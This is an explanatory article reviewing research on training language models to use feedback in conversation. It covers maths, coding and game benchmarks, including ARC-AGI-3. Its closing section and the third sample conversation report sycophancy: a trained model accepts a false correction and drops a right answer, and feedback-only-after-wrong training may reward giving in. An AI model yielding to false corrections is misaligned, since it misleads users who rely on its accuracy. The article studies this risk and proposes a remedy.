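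This is some evidence that single-turn RL doesn't damage the use of feedback, but the researchers don't give first-answer accuracy here. If single-turn RL left it unchanged, the model still corrects its wrong answers at the same rate. If RL raised it from 20% to 25%, for example, finishing at the same 32% would mean that the share of wrong first answers the model corrected fell from 15% to 9%.

Ten more tasks had no teacher. The model acted, saw what happened and acted again:

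| Task | Starting model | Single-turn RL | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 |
| Maze navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 |
| Film recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 |
| Twenty questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 |
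| Word chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 |
| Average of the rows | 48.8 | 48.3 | 53.5 |

The averages printed in the paper are about 2 points lower than these, but the gaps between the models are nearly the same.

Single-turn RL lowered six of the scores and raised four. The average loss was 0.4 points, but it would be 2.0 points without the large gain in circuit decoding. The biggest drop was in code editing, from 21.33 to 12.15. RL²F also lowered that score, so part of the drop may come from training only on maths. Code editing also requires skills other than reacting to new information, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model responded less to the results of its actions. The paper gives no margins of error for either table.

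Gemini 2.5 Flash was already post-trained, so the single-turn results show only the effect of one more round of training. If the earlier rounds had weakened its response to feedback, the scores in the "starting model" column would already reflect that loss.

### Three sample conversations

Klissarov and colleagues base their diagnosis of lost plasticity on three problems. For each, they show one conversation with the original Gemini Flash and one with the RL²F copy. They don't count how often either model repeats an answer across the whole test. The two models also receive different hints, sometimes of different quality.

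In the second pair, the correct solution changes sharply at both ends of an interval. The trained copy received feedback that this could happen, while the original model received incorrect feedback that the smooth part of the solution could meet the condition at one end. The original model later failed to use a helpful hint, but it had started with worse feedback.

The third pair is more surprising. The problem asks for a leading-order approximation to the solution of εy″ + xy′ + xy = x when ε is very small, with y(−1) = 1 and y(1) = 2. The original model answered

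1 + (e/2)(1 + erf(x/√(2ε))) + H(x)(e^(1−x) − e)

Here erf is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and H(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. After two rounds of criticism, the model gave the same answer twice more, and the paper labels both replies "Exact Repetition".

But the answer is correct. The standard method gives the same result by adding the solution near x = 0 to the solution away from x = 0, then subtracting the part they share. The trained copy gave a different formula, 1 + ½(1 + erf(x/√(2ε)))e^(1−x), which the checker accepted. The difference between the two formulas shrinks towards zero with √ε and is below 0.05 everywhere when ε is 0.01. Both are valid leading-order approximations, so the original model was right to keep its answer.

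The trained copy had started with the same formula. When the teacher called the term with H(x) incorrect, the copy agreed and switched to the formula that the checker accepted. Its final answer wasn't wrong, but it had accepted a false correction. The paper presents this as an example of greater plasticity.

### Reinforcement learning, imitation and asking questions

Cook and colleagues studied similar training in more detail. They mainly trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, and repeated the core experiments with Qwen3 8B. They trained on 2,000 olympiad maths problems with up to four turns each, then tested on 500 others with up to ten turns. The reward for a right answer shrank by 30% with each turn, from 1 on the first to 0.34 on the fourth.

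The researchers compared two ways of learning from these conversations. In the supervised version, the starting model held many conversations with the teacher and was then trained to imitate its own turns in the successful ones. In the online version, the model kept generating new conversations as it improved, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. Online RL worked much better than supervised training. After training on conversations of at most four turns, the model continued to benefit from feedback for up to ten turns.

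Cook and colleagues ran a further comparison that helps separate better use of feedback from better mathematics. Training on conversations requires more generated text than single-turn RL, so they gave one single-turn version 32 attempts per problem instead of 8. It matched the conversation-trained model on first answers but fell increasingly behind as the conversations went on. Klissarov and colleagues saw improvements in later turns on programming problems, although they had trained Gemma only on maths.

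Cook and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer after each teacher message. It fell steadily in a model trained on successful ten-turn conversations and showed no clear trend in the starting model. Unlike a count of corrections, the loss can show that a hint made the right answer more likely even if that answer did not become the model's first choice.

Training on maths also improved the use of test results to fix programs, and training on programming improved the use of hints in maths. A stronger teacher gave more useful hints at test time, but its strength made much less difference during training, so developers may not need an expensive teacher model to train with.

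Another test revealed each problem one piece at a time, as a user might who forgets to mention something. The table gives the maths scores after different kinds of training on olympiad problems, with margins of error of 1 to 2 points for the trained models:

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Single-turn, supervised | 92.5 | 63.3 |
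| Single-turn RL | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Conversations, supervised | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Conversations, RL | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Single-turn RL again caused no visible drop in accuracy. It raised the maths score by 2.4 points when the model received all the information at once and by 1.0 when the information arrived gradually. On programming problems, it barely changed either score (76.3 to 77.1 and 51.5 to 51.6). RL on conversations narrowed the gap between the two maths scores from 29 points to 24, so even the model trained this way lost much of its accuracy when information arrived gradually.

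One reason for the gap is that models guess before they have the whole problem. Training on conversations made them ask more questions, but only slowly. The researchers therefore added an earlier supervised stage, called Q-priming, in which they sometimes replaced the student's wrong answer with a question. They showed the student the solution before it wrote the question, so that it would ask for something useful. The chance of a replacement began at 75% and fell by a quarter each turn.

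After Q-priming and RL, the model made far fewer premature attempts than before and was over five times more likely to ask a clarifying question. It also solved more maths problems than a model trained with the same two stages but without the added questions. Shaikh and colleagues found that preference data can favour immediate answers over questions, and Q-priming shows that developers can train a model towards asking questions instead.

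Cook and colleagues suspect that ordinary post-training weakens a base model's ability to adapt in conversation, citing MINT and work by Shaikh and colleagues. Their own experiments don't test this because they don't include the base version of Gemma.

Other methods train models both with and without feedback. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) samples one answer without feedback and another with a judge's comments, then rewards the model for improving both. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* trains on school maths problems that GPT-4o split into a series of instructions. It reports better multi-turn results in programming and summarisation, with no loss in single-turn performance.

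Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's messages. The student doesn't see the solution, so it has to learn to find the mistake from the attempt alone. At test time, it can write its own criticism and revise its answer. In their tests, this version did better than a model that received hints from a teacher that could see the solution.

### Learning a game by playing it

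The models in these two papers date from 2025. Newer models have been tested on ARC-AGI-3, which measures whether a model can learn the rules of a game by playing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, 110 of them private. On each turn, the model sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. It is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the model has to remember what it has learned.

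The feedback here is whatever happens on the grid after each action. The score for a level is

(actions a person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and later levels count for more. In the official tests, a model has to stop after about five times the human number of actions, so every level it completes scores at least about 4%. The four leading models tested at the launch in March 2026 scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which means that they left most levels unfinished.

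By November, the best score on the same kind of private games was far higher:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from Mowshowitz's (2026) *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A model would score 70.3% if it finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human figure.

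The two setups differ mainly in what the model can retain. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compresses long histories. With reasoning effort at the maximum in both, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one.

OpenAI had noticed this problem with an earlier model and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. A tester who saw only the lower score could have thought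 the model was forgetting information that the setup had in fact deleted.

Outside researchers have also raised scores by changing how a model records what it learns. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check it against everything seen so far. With two Claude models, this method scored 99% on the public games. Those games are easier than the private ones, and the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had an open Qwen model keep files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. It scored 75.56 on a competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

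These results show that models can still adapt in context after extensive post-training. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had such training, does well on unfamiliar games, and it couldn't if it stuck to its first guess about the rules.

But nobody appears to have published an ARC-AGI-3 score for a base model, so the results can't show whether post-training improved or weakened this ability. The models in the table also differ in size, pretraining and other ways. *ARC-AGI-3* says that "base LLMs" still do badly on the foundation's first benchmark, but it uses the term for models without extra reasoning at test time, which could include post-trained ones. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks.

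Learning from a game also differs from learning from a person, because the grid in ARC-AGI-3 shows the true result of each action, while a user can be vague or mistaken. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee that a model will respond well to users.

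A tester could use recorded games to compare a trained model with the base model it started from. The tester would give both models the same record of play, cut off after 0, 10, 50 and 200 actions, and measure each model's loss on the next change in the grid. A base model can do this because it only has to continue a text. The loss at 0 actions reflects each model's prior expectations, and the fall in loss from there shows how much the model has learned from the game. Several recordings of each game would be best, because a single stretch of play can get easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

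### Whether the training teaches models to give in

In both of the February methods, the teacher gives feedback only after a wrong answer, because a right one ends the conversation. A student that dropped its answer at every objection would never lose reward for it, so the training gives it no incentive to distinguish true corrections from false ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on criticism with other methods may also learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

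Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy and leave the question to later work. Neither paper reports a test with false corrections. Sycophancy also wouldn't show up in the scores, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt is right, so a model can't lose points by abandoning a right answer. The closest thing to evidence is the third sample conversation, where the trained copy gave in to a false criticism and the original model didn't, but one example can't show how common this is.

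To find out, a tester could compare the acceptance scores and odds ratios of the starting model, the version trained with single-turn RL and the version trained on conversations.

A possible remedy is to include conversations in which the teacher disputes a right answer and the student earns its reward by keeping it. The mix matters. Suppose a share f of the objections are false, and the student has a probability c of fixing a wrong answer when it tries. These are its average rewards, if changing a right answer always makes it wrong:

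| Strategy | Average reward | With c = 0.4 and f = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Always change the answer | (1 − f)c | 0.28 |
| Never change it | f | 0.29 |
| Change it only when the objection is true | (1 − f)c + f | 0.57 |

A student can earn almost as much reward by always giving in as by judging each objection correctly if very few objections are false, or by never giving in if too many are. Judging correctly gains the student the most when always giving in and never giving in earn the same reward. This happens when the share of objections that are false is f = c/(1 + c), where c is the share of its mistakes that the student fixes. That share is about 29% for a student that fixes 40% of its mistakes and 44% for one that fixes 80%, so a developer may need to add more false objections as the student improves.
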